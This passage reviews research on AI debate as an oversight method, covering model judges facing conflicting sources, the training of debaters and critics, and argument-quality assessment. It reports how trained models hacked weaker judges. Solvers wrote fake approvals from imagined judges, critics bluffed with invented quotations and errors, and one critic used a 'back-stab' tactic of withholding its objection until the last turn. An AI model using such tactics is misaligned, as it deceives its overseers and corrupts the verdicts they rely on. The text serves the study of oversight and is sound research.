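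Debate can leave a model judge roughly where it started if the judge has no way to rank the two sides. This matches the calculation above, in which two sources of equal merit cancel out. Carro and colleagues told some of their model judges to adopt a general belief about the topic, which was either true or false. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, changed accuracy much more, from 92% to 75% with a true belief and from 11% to 21% with a false one.

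Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to persuade than some other models. When it was given a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. The instructions may also have confused the judges by telling them to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handle these conflicting instructions.

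The people in the COVID-19 study behaved a little like this too. Among judges who started with the wrong answer and less than 40% confidence, 62% switched to the right one after debate. Among those who started wrong and more than 70% confident, only 33% switched after debate, compared with 42% after consultancy, though that difference could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information and less when it has to overturn a belief. If so, when sources conflict and the judge already leans the wrong way, quoting both sources isn't enough, and someone also has to explain what is wrong with the one the judge trusts.

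### Giving each document its own advocate

Conflicting sources are a practical problem for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model to help it answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called RAMDocs, which has 500 questions with about five or six documents each. Some documents disagree because the question is ambiguous. For example, a page about the basketball player Michael Jordan gives his birth year as 1963, while a page about a professor of the same name gives 1956. Other documents are false or irrelevant. A system has to give every valid answer and no false ones.

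MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of a model, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator model compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. Each copy then reads both and can keep or change its own answer, and the process runs for up to three rounds.

The first round resembles a judge reading independent arguments, so tests with fewer rounds bear on whether rebuttal helps. Wang and colleagues ran these tests with Llama 3.3 70B on RAMDocs and on FaithEval, which includes false documents but has only one right answer per question. On FaithEval, allowing three rounds instead of one raised accuracy by 5.3 points with the aggregator and by 21.1 points without it. On RAMDocs, extra rounds hardly helped when the aggregator was used. The share of the aggregator's answers that were correct rose from 67.4% to 68.6%, but it missed slightly more of the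 valid answers.

Carefully comparing independent answers therefore gave much of the benefit that extra rounds would otherwise have added. But these rounds are a poor test of refutation, because no copy was trying to win and each answered a summary without seeing the other documents.

The copies also had little basis for undercutting each other's documents. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in a genuine page with a plausible wrong one, so there was no suspicious author or telltale mistake in method to point to. The only grounds for doubting a document were that it was outnumbered or contradicted what the model had learned in training. When Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents to a pair of true ones, the scores of two rival methods fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest.

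On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 31% without documents and 21% when it read them all in one prompt. With MADAM-RAG, it scored 38.5%. A weak judge may thus do better without contradictory sources than with them, unless it has help weighing them.

### Fact-checking debates with retrieved evidence

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues used a more adversarial design. In their system, ED2D, two teams of GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news claim is real or fake, in an opening, a rebuttal, a free debate and a closing statement. During the free debate, the system searches Wikipedia and sorts the passages it finds into supporting, refuting and neutral. A panel of judge models scores the teams on five criteria, including the reliability of their sources.

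Han and colleagues tested ED2D and simpler methods on 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed in the first half of 2025.

| Method | Accuracy without retrieved evidence | Accuracy with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering directly | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Two debaters and four turns | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Five-stage debate | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Evidence helped the single model most. Once the single model had the evidence, a simple four-turn debate scored only 1.3 points higher, a difference well within chance. The five-stage debate did better, but it also had more agents, assigned expert roles and a panel of judges, so the improvement can't be credited to rebuttal.

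No version of the system left out the rebuttal stage. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes an earlier version without retrieval, in which Han, Zheng and Tang replaced the model at one stage with a weaker or stronger one. Using a stronger model at any stage improved the result. This shows that the quality of each stage matters, but not that including a rebuttal helps, because a bad rebuttal can do harm even if leaving it out would not.

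The debates also rarely set one source against another, since both teams drew on Wikipedia. In one example, the claim was that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air. The team defending it cited a summary of research on airborne droplets. The other team argued that there was little evidence of people falling ill this way, objecting to the scope of the research rather than citing a contrary study. The judges sided with the first team.

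### Two reports and no reply

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment with human readers that is closer to the bridge dispute than their debates are. They showed 100 people claims that ED2D had got wrong. Some readers saw only the claims, some also saw ED2D's mistaken verdict with its debate, and some saw the Snopes article instead. A final group saw both explanations, which reached opposite verdicts, with neither containing a rebuttal of the other.

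| What readers saw | Correct on false claims | Correct on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's mistaken explanation | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| The Snopes article | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both explanations | 68.0% | 75.6% |

Readers who saw both the Snopes article and ED2D's mistaken explanation did much better than those who saw only the mistaken explanation, and somewhat better than those who saw neither. This supports the prediction that exposing a conflict protects a judge even when nobody replies. But they scored 13 points lower on false claims and seven points lower on true ones than readers who saw only the Snopes article. A good reply, such as the Snopes editor pointing out the mistake in ED2D's debate, might recover roughly that much. However, each group had only 25 people, and they may have found a professional editor's writing more convincing for reasons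 unrelated to the evidence.

When debaters cite no sources and can't reply to each other, a judge may choose a confident falsehood over a plainly stated truth. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested this with three copies of the same model. One explained the correct answer to a general-knowledge question neutrally, another defended a common misconception as forcefully as it could, and the third, acting as judge, chose between them. The judge sometimes chose the misconception, even when the models were small, and was often very confident in its mistake. The setup favored the misconception, though, because only its defender was allowed to persuade. Agarwal and Khanna propose letting the neutral model reply, but they didn't test this.

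### How models rank sources by themselves

Replies about reliability are less necessary if the judge already ranks sources sensibly, but early evidence suggested that model judges didn't. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side each model took. The models mostly sided with the paragraph that was more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference, or even counted against a paragraph. Adding a first line that identified the question as the text's topic made a paragraph win substantially more often.

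Wan and colleagues didn't explicitly give the models the web address or the date of each page, so the models had to judge each page largely by its text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming the source. They wrote 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, places and products, so that no model could know the answer from training. They attributed each fact to an invented source and measured how far this shifted the answers of 13 open-weight models.

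The models largely agreed in preferring government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. A judge with these preferences could settle some disputes between conflicting sources without hearing any argument about their reliability. It would go wrong whenever the agency was mistaken and the individual was right, so the debater relying on the individual would have to explain why the case was an exception.

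Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users in three ways. When two users each posted the same table of facts, all the models switched to the users' version, and the average preference moved by about 34 percentage points. When the table appeared once with both users' names on it, the preference moved by only six points, but when a single user's table appeared twice, it moved by 30. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

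Debaters could exploit this by quoting the same weak source in every round. They could also correct it, since "those two tables are the same post" is a short, checkable undercutting argument. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Additional training combined with an instruction to consider credibility worked better in the one small model they tried, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Pointing to the specific copied table might also work better than a general warning.

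A judge in this experiment could reasonably answer that it couldn't tell, especially when neither fact had a named source. But when Schuster and colleagues offered that option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less. A protocol that lets such a judge decide when to stop may end conflicting-source debates before the judge has the arguments it needs.

A model's answer about which sources are more credible doesn't reliably predict its verdicts either. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one kind of source as more credible and then followed the other when the facts conflicted. Wan and colleagues had earlier found little relation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often the model sided with it.

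### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the kind of dispute and whether there are replies. No other study seems to either, but one would be easy to miss because disputes between conflicting sources have no settled name.

| Study | Where each side's evidence comes from | Do sources conflict? | Does it compare debates with and without replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Supplied web pages, accurate and false | Yes | No |
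| Carro and colleagues | The debaters' own knowledge | There are none | No |
| Wang and colleagues | One supplied document per model | Yes | Partly, but models revise their answers and don't attack each other |
| Han and colleagues | The debaters' own knowledge and Wikipedia | Seldom | No |
| Agarwal and Khanna | A supplied answer and the model's own knowledge | There are none | No, there are never replies |
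| Elasky and colleagues | A problem that everyone can see | No | Yes, but the critic's opening always remains |

A direct test would need four conditions.

| | Independent arguments | Exchange of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed source | The judge has to notice a misleading quotation alone | The opponent can supply the missing line |
| Two conflicting sources | The judge sees the conflict but has to rank the sources alone | The opponent can attack the source |

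The experimenter would measure how much accuracy the exchange adds in each row, then subtract the first row's gain from the second's. A positive difference would mean that conflict makes replies more valuable. If accuracy is around 75%, the experiment would need roughly 590 separate judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the gains. Model judges could supply these cheaply, but human judges would need more than twice as many sessions as Rahman and colleagues ran.

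The two rows also have to be equally solvable. A careful reader of one report can often reach certainty, but a judge who knows everything about the engineer and the inspector in the example above can still be right only 79% of the time. Replies could then improve the judge's accuracy less in the second row, whichever prediction was true. The experimenter could avoid this by inventing the sources, as Schuster and colleagues did, and giving the debaters facts that settle which one to trust, such as a logbook showing that the engineer never visited the bridge. Some debates should leave those facts out, to test what happens when the debaters can only trade accusations.

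A third column, with a critique but no answer to it, would separate the two kinds of reply. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, where everyone could see the problem, speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed the verdict for the pairs that benefited from debate. Later speeches might change it more often when sources conflict, because an unsupported attack on a source's honesty is easy to make and the other side may be the only one who knows it is false.

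Existing systems could supply part of the second row. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one agent argues from the evidence that supports a health claim and another from the evidence against it. The judge reads both opening statements before the first round of replies, and after each round it can give a verdict or ask for another round. Recording an extra verdict straight after the openings would show what the replies add, with almost no extra computation. However, the debaters would have written those openings expecting a reply, as in any debate cut short.

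## Training debaters to refute

Nearly all the model debaters in the experiments described so far were prompted to debate and received no reward for winning. Training on a judge's verdicts might teach them to find real flaws or merely to bluff, and either would change how much a reply helps the judge. Researchers have been training debaters since at least 2023, and several studies from 2026 examine what a critic or a reply adds to the training.

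### Early debaters that barely answered each other

A 2023 project at Anthropic trained debaters without letting them reply to each other, because earlier debaters there had often failed to engage with each other and lost coherence over several rounds (Radhakrishnan, 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). Two copies of a Claude 2 model each wrote one argument about a hidden QuALITY story without seeing the other's, though each could try to rebut objections it expected. The copy the judge favoured received a positive reward, and the other received an equal negative one.

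After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge, which could account for the whole gain. Radhakrishnan also found no strong link between the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) let debaters reply to each other. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, wrote opening speeches at the same time, read each other's, and then wrote a second speech. At each turn during training, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the debater's side.

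The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training did not reward debaters for being right. Consultants trained in a similar way became more persuasive, but their judge became no more accurate.

To see how much refutation mattered, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three ways of using consultants.

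| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate, with one round of replies | 77% |

Debate beats a single consultant by nine points, and the pair of independent arguments in the third row accounts for seven of them. The other two could come from the replies or from training, since the debaters trained against an opponent and the consultants didn't. The judge was also just as accurate on debates with no second speech.

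The debaters learned the outward form of refutation. In one debate, about why a family is travelling through space, each debater begins its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, then largely returns to its own case. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such passages affected the verdict, and couldn't tell whether the refutations were empty or the judge was ignoring them. Their debater was much weaker than its judge, so a more capable model might have learned more.

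Training against an opponent did change how the debaters used evidence. By the end, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. The debaters' success also carried over better to another judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Across training checkpoints, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests the consultants had learned tricks specific to the judge they trained with.

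### Rewarding solutions that survive a critique

The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its work. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues never updated the judge, and they used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

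The same model plays both Alice, who writes the solution, and Bob, who criticises it. Each can reason privately before speaking. Alice's reward is her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's is the rest. A vote of six to two in Alice's favour gives her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The solution-only version, A, omits Bob. In the version with a rebuttal, ABA, Alice's rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution.

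The training procedure assigns credit to speeches by picking one turn at random, generating several versions of it, and continuing the debate to the end from each. Suppose that, after Bob's critiques, four versions of Alice's solution receive seven, six, two and one votes. Training then makes solutions like the first two more likely. Bob's critiques earn credit in the same way, but in AB the judge votes straight after the critique, while in ABA Alice replies first, so the critique must still convince the judge after her reply.

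| What Alice's reward depends on | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, after her solution alone (A) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| The true answer | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on true answers shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge. The model trained this way did 4.67 percentage points better than A, and AB did 2.11 points better than A. Kenton and colleagues divide 2.11 by 4.67 to conclude that debate recovered 45% of the gap.

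This percentage is much less certain than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small differences. If the real peak for AB were at the lower end of its interval, the share recovered would be about 23%. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The four AB runs weren't exact repeats either, because three had different word limits for Bob and the fourth used a different prompt.

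The critic's more useful benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy began to fall as training went on, even though the judge's approval kept rising. On a real task with no answer key, nobody would see accuracy falling, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

### How a judge fails without a critic

Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. A judge that accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.63. Now suppose Alice gets no better at mathematics but learns to make wrong answers look better, and the judge accepts 69 right ones and 27 wrong ones. Her average reward, which is the share of solutions accepted, rises from 0.75 to 0.96,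 while the coefficient falls to 0.20.

Something like this happened in the runs without Bob. Alice began to write lines for an imaginary judge or an imaginary Bob. In one wrong solution, her Bob can't find any flaws and her judge finds the logic clean. About 90% of her solutions contained such lines by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The real judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge increasingly repeated her steps instead of checking them.

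The standard prompt tells Alice that an opponent called Bob will scrutinise her work, and the baseline apparently used the same prompt. If so, Alice was warned of a critique in those runs but none followed, and the warning alone didn't keep her honest.

Smaller models show the same pattern with less dramatic mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models on primary-school word problems with only a judge's approval as the reward. The share of one model's answers that its judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In a typical case from another run, every step is correct until the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted this answer, but a critic could have pointed out the error in one line.

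Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang's results suggest that the judge's skill may matter more than the gap between judge and model. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge that was further ahead of its model was fooled sooner. However, Wang tested only 12 pairings, too few to separate the two explanations, and almost all the judges were at least as strong as the models.

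Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup close to independent arguments. They showed the judge two separately written solutions to the same problem and rewarded whichever the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did with a single solution, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, and two solutions often reach the same answer, in which case they differ only in style. The result still suggests that a second argument doesn't protect a judge during training the way a critique does.

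### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no advantage for ABA over AB. Bob's critiques already kept the verdicts reliable, so there were few errors for Alice's reply to correct.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. There was now a clear order in how reliable the verdicts stayed, with ABA first, then AB, then A, and the accuracy of Alice's solutions followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained Alice to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critique.

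This is the most direct evidence that a rebuttal can help in training, but it is weak. Kenton and colleagues don't report the number of runs or an interval for the comparison, so each curve might come from a single run. They also didn't test whether the content of the rebuttal mattered. Bob has the advantage of speaking last in AB, and giving Alice the last word might partly cancel that advantage even if she said nothing useful. Replacing her rebuttals with general statements of confidence would show how much of the gain depends on answering Bob.

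In one transcript with a successful rebuttal, Alice correctly solves a pair of equations. Bob urges the judge to look hard at her analysis of a function's slope, implying a mistake without naming one. Alice replies that her derivative is standard and correct, restates where the function rises and falls, and calls the criticism baseless. The judge rules for her, noting that Bob has offered no valid challenge to her calculation. Without her reply, a hurried judge might have believed there was a flaw.

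As training continued, many of Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with these rebuttals than without them, and Alice's first solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentatively positive result for adding turns, though they say the rebuttals were not what they had hoped for.

### Critics that win with bad objections

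In early experiments with no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, they grew longer and longer because the judge tended to believe longer ones. Bob soon won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer distinguishes better solutions from worse ones.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting more from the reward the further a critique ran over. All three limits worked about equally well. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy held. The drawback is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

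Within these limits, Bob learned some real refutation. In one debate, Alice minimises an expression by assuming that a quantity can reach its lower bound. Bob points out that at that bound, the equation she relies on has only one real root, but it needs three positive ones. The judge checks this and rules against her. Bob also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority.

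The reward influenced Bob more than his instructions did. Under a prompt to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way under a prompt to simply make the strongest case against Alice. With the weakened judge, he often bluffed in AB, inventing quotations from her solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question.

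In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest Bob is acceptable because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who must make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They were still disappointed by the transcripts, in which Bob shouted about catastrophic flaws. They worry that the limits needed to contain him might also stop him from explaining subtle mistakes.

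A related experiment partly supports their argument. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

### An objection saved for the last turn

In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. One protocol consisted of a solution and a critique. A longer one added a rebuttal and then a final speech by the critic.

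With this judge, both protocols produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the methods did about equally well. These results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

In the longer protocol, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a back-stab, in which it agreed in its first speech that the solution looked correct, leaving the proposer nothing to rebut, and then declared the solution wrong in its last speech.

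A rebuttal round therefore protects a judge only if the critic has to make its objections before the rebuttal. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. A simpler rule would bar new objections from the last speech, as some debating competitions do. In ABA, Alice speaks last, so Bob can't hold an objection back until after her rebuttal.

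Solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse, probably because training compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones. The training method subtracts the average reward of eight attempts from each attempt's reward, so correct attempts tend to score above that average. This would stop working if the critic learned to defeat all solutions equally often, as Bob nearly did without word limits.

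The two teams' results may differ because of their judges and tasks. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had almost mastered both solving and judging its problems before training. Wells and colleagues saw the same decline, only slower, with a stronger judge. They attribute it to the rules of the game, in which the critic always gains by calling a solution wrong and always has the last word. Both are also true of AB, so the word limits may have kept that game balanced.

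### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A critic might rely on bluffs because it can't tell which solutions are wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately on solutions from a fixed model, using the true answers to determine the reward. In one version, they rewarded Bob for correctly saying whether a solution was right. In another, they rewarded Bob for getting the usual judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or supporting it.

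Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he learned to convince the judge only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its initial assessment.

In the ordinary AB runs, Bob seems to have stopped improving early. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, Bob improved only during roughly the first quarter of training, and Alice until about 40% of the way through. Bob's ability to judge solutions suggests that he could have become a better critic, but training him to win this judge's votes didn't make him one.

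The rules of the game make refutation harder because the judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Even if Bob exposes a real gap in her reasoning, a careful judge may still have to solve the problem itself, which it was too weak to do reliably. Showing one bad step would do more to decide the debate on a task where the reasoning counted as well as the answer.

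### Picking the best of many critiques

Training runs are expensive to repeat, so *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) instead selected the best of many speeches, as Khan and colleagues had. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge gave the probability that the solution was correct.

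A best-of-10 proposer draws ten solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest, while a best-of-10 critic draws ten critiques and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, best-of-n picks the solution with rank r with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions, best-of-10 picks the top-ranked solution 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice.

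The researchers tested 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On programming, selecting solutions by the judge's unaided score made them less accurate, a small case of judge hacking. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also raised accuracy on the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, the gains were larger than from letting the proposer think longer. Unlike most tests of model judges, this one showed a benefit from replies, but it measured which solutions the selection favoured rather than how often the judge was right.

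Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals added almost nothing. An ordinary critique from a prompted model was enough on most questions. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging one mattered little except in the programming debates with rebuttals.

One programming example shows why a stronger critique sometimes helped. The program used a made-up formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a set of branching paths. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, concluded each time that the formula happened to be right, and insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic calculated an average of 4 moves for a hub with two neighbours, where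 the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true average in that case is 5 moves. The strong critique was right that the formula is wrong, but its counterexample contained a mistake the judge didn't notice. A critic that can win with a wrong number against an incorrect program could also do so against a correct one, where letting the proposer redo the sum would matter most.

The finding that critics needn't be optimised seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic at all. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Perhaps a proposer learns what a fixed critic misses over a long training run, whereas choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions doesn't give it the chance. Gould and colleagues suggest that they may not have applied enough optimisation pressure for a trained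 critic to be worthwhile. But Wells and colleagues mention unpublished results in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. It isn't yet clear whether training the critic is worth the trouble.

### Why a reply could matter only in training

Elasky and colleagues found that, with debaters that had not been trained to debate, speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed the verdict when debate was useful. Replies could still be valuable in training, because debaters also learn from the verdict what to say in later debates.

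Suppose that, if nobody replies, a bluff wins Bob five of the eight votes and a real but less dramatic objection wins him four. Training without replies will push him towards bluffing. If Alice can reply, and the bluff then wins only two votes while the real objection still wins four, training will push him towards the real objection. Once he has stopped bluffing, deleting Alice's replies from the finished debates would change few verdicts, but removing them from training would lead him to bluff again.

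No study has yet shown this. In the runs with the weakened judge, Bob's critiques looked much the same whether or not Alice could reply, so the rebuttals don't seem to have made him more honest. The judge's attention to the mathematics did improve, and Alice's solutions improved with it. A simpler explanation fits better: trained critics bluff, a weak judge believes them, and a reply corrects enough verdicts to make Alice's reward more accurate. The untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues studied rarely bluffed, so a reply had less to correct.

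An experiment could test the two explanations by having a Bob trained with AB and a Bob trained with ABA criticise the same correct solutions before the same judge, with no replies. If the possibility of a reply had taught Bob to be more careful, the judge would reject fewer correct solutions after hearing the ABA-trained Bob. If the judge rejected equally many after hearing either Bob, the benefit of the rebuttal would come from correcting verdicts during training.

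## Training models to compare and resolve arguments

In most studies of debate training, researchers train only the debaters, but they could train the judge instead. A judge that could find the flaw in Ana's case by itself wouldn't need Ben to point it out, so two independent arguments might be enough.

A judge has to decide which of two cases is stronger and whether an objection defeats the claim it attacks. When there are many claims and objections, it also has to work out which conclusion remains undefeated, which is called argument resolution. Researchers have a lot of data on comparing arguments, but the labels record what people found convincing rather than what was true. Neural networks resolve arguments almost perfectly when they are given a list of the attacks. There is less evidence on whether models can recognise a successful objection.

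### Learning what people find convincing

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) had five people compare each of 16,927 pairs of arguments from two debate websites. In one pair, both writers want schools to make physical education compulsory. One claims that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from a lack of physical activity. The other complains that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything else. Four of the five people preferred the first argument, one of them because it used statistics.

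Nobody had to check that figure, and the instructions told people not to judge whether the proposition was true. The labels therefore record which argument people found convincing. Models trained on these labels agreed with people about 76–78% of the time on new topics, while a good human annotator reached 93.5% in a pilot. A debate judge trained this way might learn to reward statistics, including ones a dishonest debater made up.

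The task also differs from judging a debate because the two arguments in each pair always supported the same side. Habernal and Gurevych chose such pairs so that people's own opinions would influence the comparison less.

After they discarded ties and some contradictory pairs, the remaining comparisons fit a single ranking, in which if argument A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Later researchers often build such rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength γᵢ. The probability that people prefer argument i to argument j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), so an argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons.

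A ranking of this kind cannot describe how replies work. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule for a sequential debate, aspect 2 answers aspect 1, aspect 5 answers aspect 2, and aspect 1 answers aspect 5. These replies form a cycle, which would be impossible if each aspect had a fixed strength. A model can therefore learn to rank arguments well without learning which arguments answer which others.

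More data doesn't change what the labels measure. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected quality ratings for 6,300 arguments and separate comparisons of 14,000 pairs, and the two sets of labels were surprisingly consistent. But people can agree about which argument is better written or better supported without knowing which conclusion is right. Personality and existing opinions also affect how persuasive people find an argument, according to earlier evidence cited in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018).

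### Language models as judges of arguments

Recent tests mostly measure whether a language model judges arguments as people do. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models repeat human comparisons of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. The models separately judged logic, persuasiveness and "dialectical" quality, which is how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement, for instance by rebutting counterarguments.

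The best model, Llama-70B, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, where 0 means two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. But only one person judged each pair, so the data don't show how closely a second person would have agreed with the first, and 0.493 might be close to the best any judge could do.

Some models do match individual human raters on longer texts. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Fifteen people had rated each speech on how good an opening speech it was for its side. The strongest models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. They ranked the speeches in a similar order to the human raters but gave much lower scores than the raters did to speeches from older computer systems. Five of the judge models also rated speeches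 by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, though no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches.

A model could match human ratings perfectly and still be a poor judge of debates. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, people tended to choose the answer with the longer argument and more quotations, and a model that copied human judgments would probably copy this habit. *Debatable Intelligence* also used only opening speeches that nobody had answered, so its test shows little about how a model handles a rebuttal.

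Keeping a case fixed while changing the advocate can separate the quality of the case from the advocate's skill. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to legal decisions, first identifying stronger and weaker advocates, then measuring how much a model's decisions depend on which of them wrote the arguments. Some persuadability is desirable, because a good legal judge should respond to compelling arguments. On questions with known answers, the same method could show whether a debate judge had learned to follow the evidence or the more eloquent advocate.

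### Telling whether an objection succeeds

In the bridge dispute, Ben objects that Ana's quotation gives the time of the closure but not the cause. To learn why this objection works, a model would need many arguments paired with replies, each pair labeled to show whether the reply defeats the argument. The datasets of convincing arguments don't have these labels.

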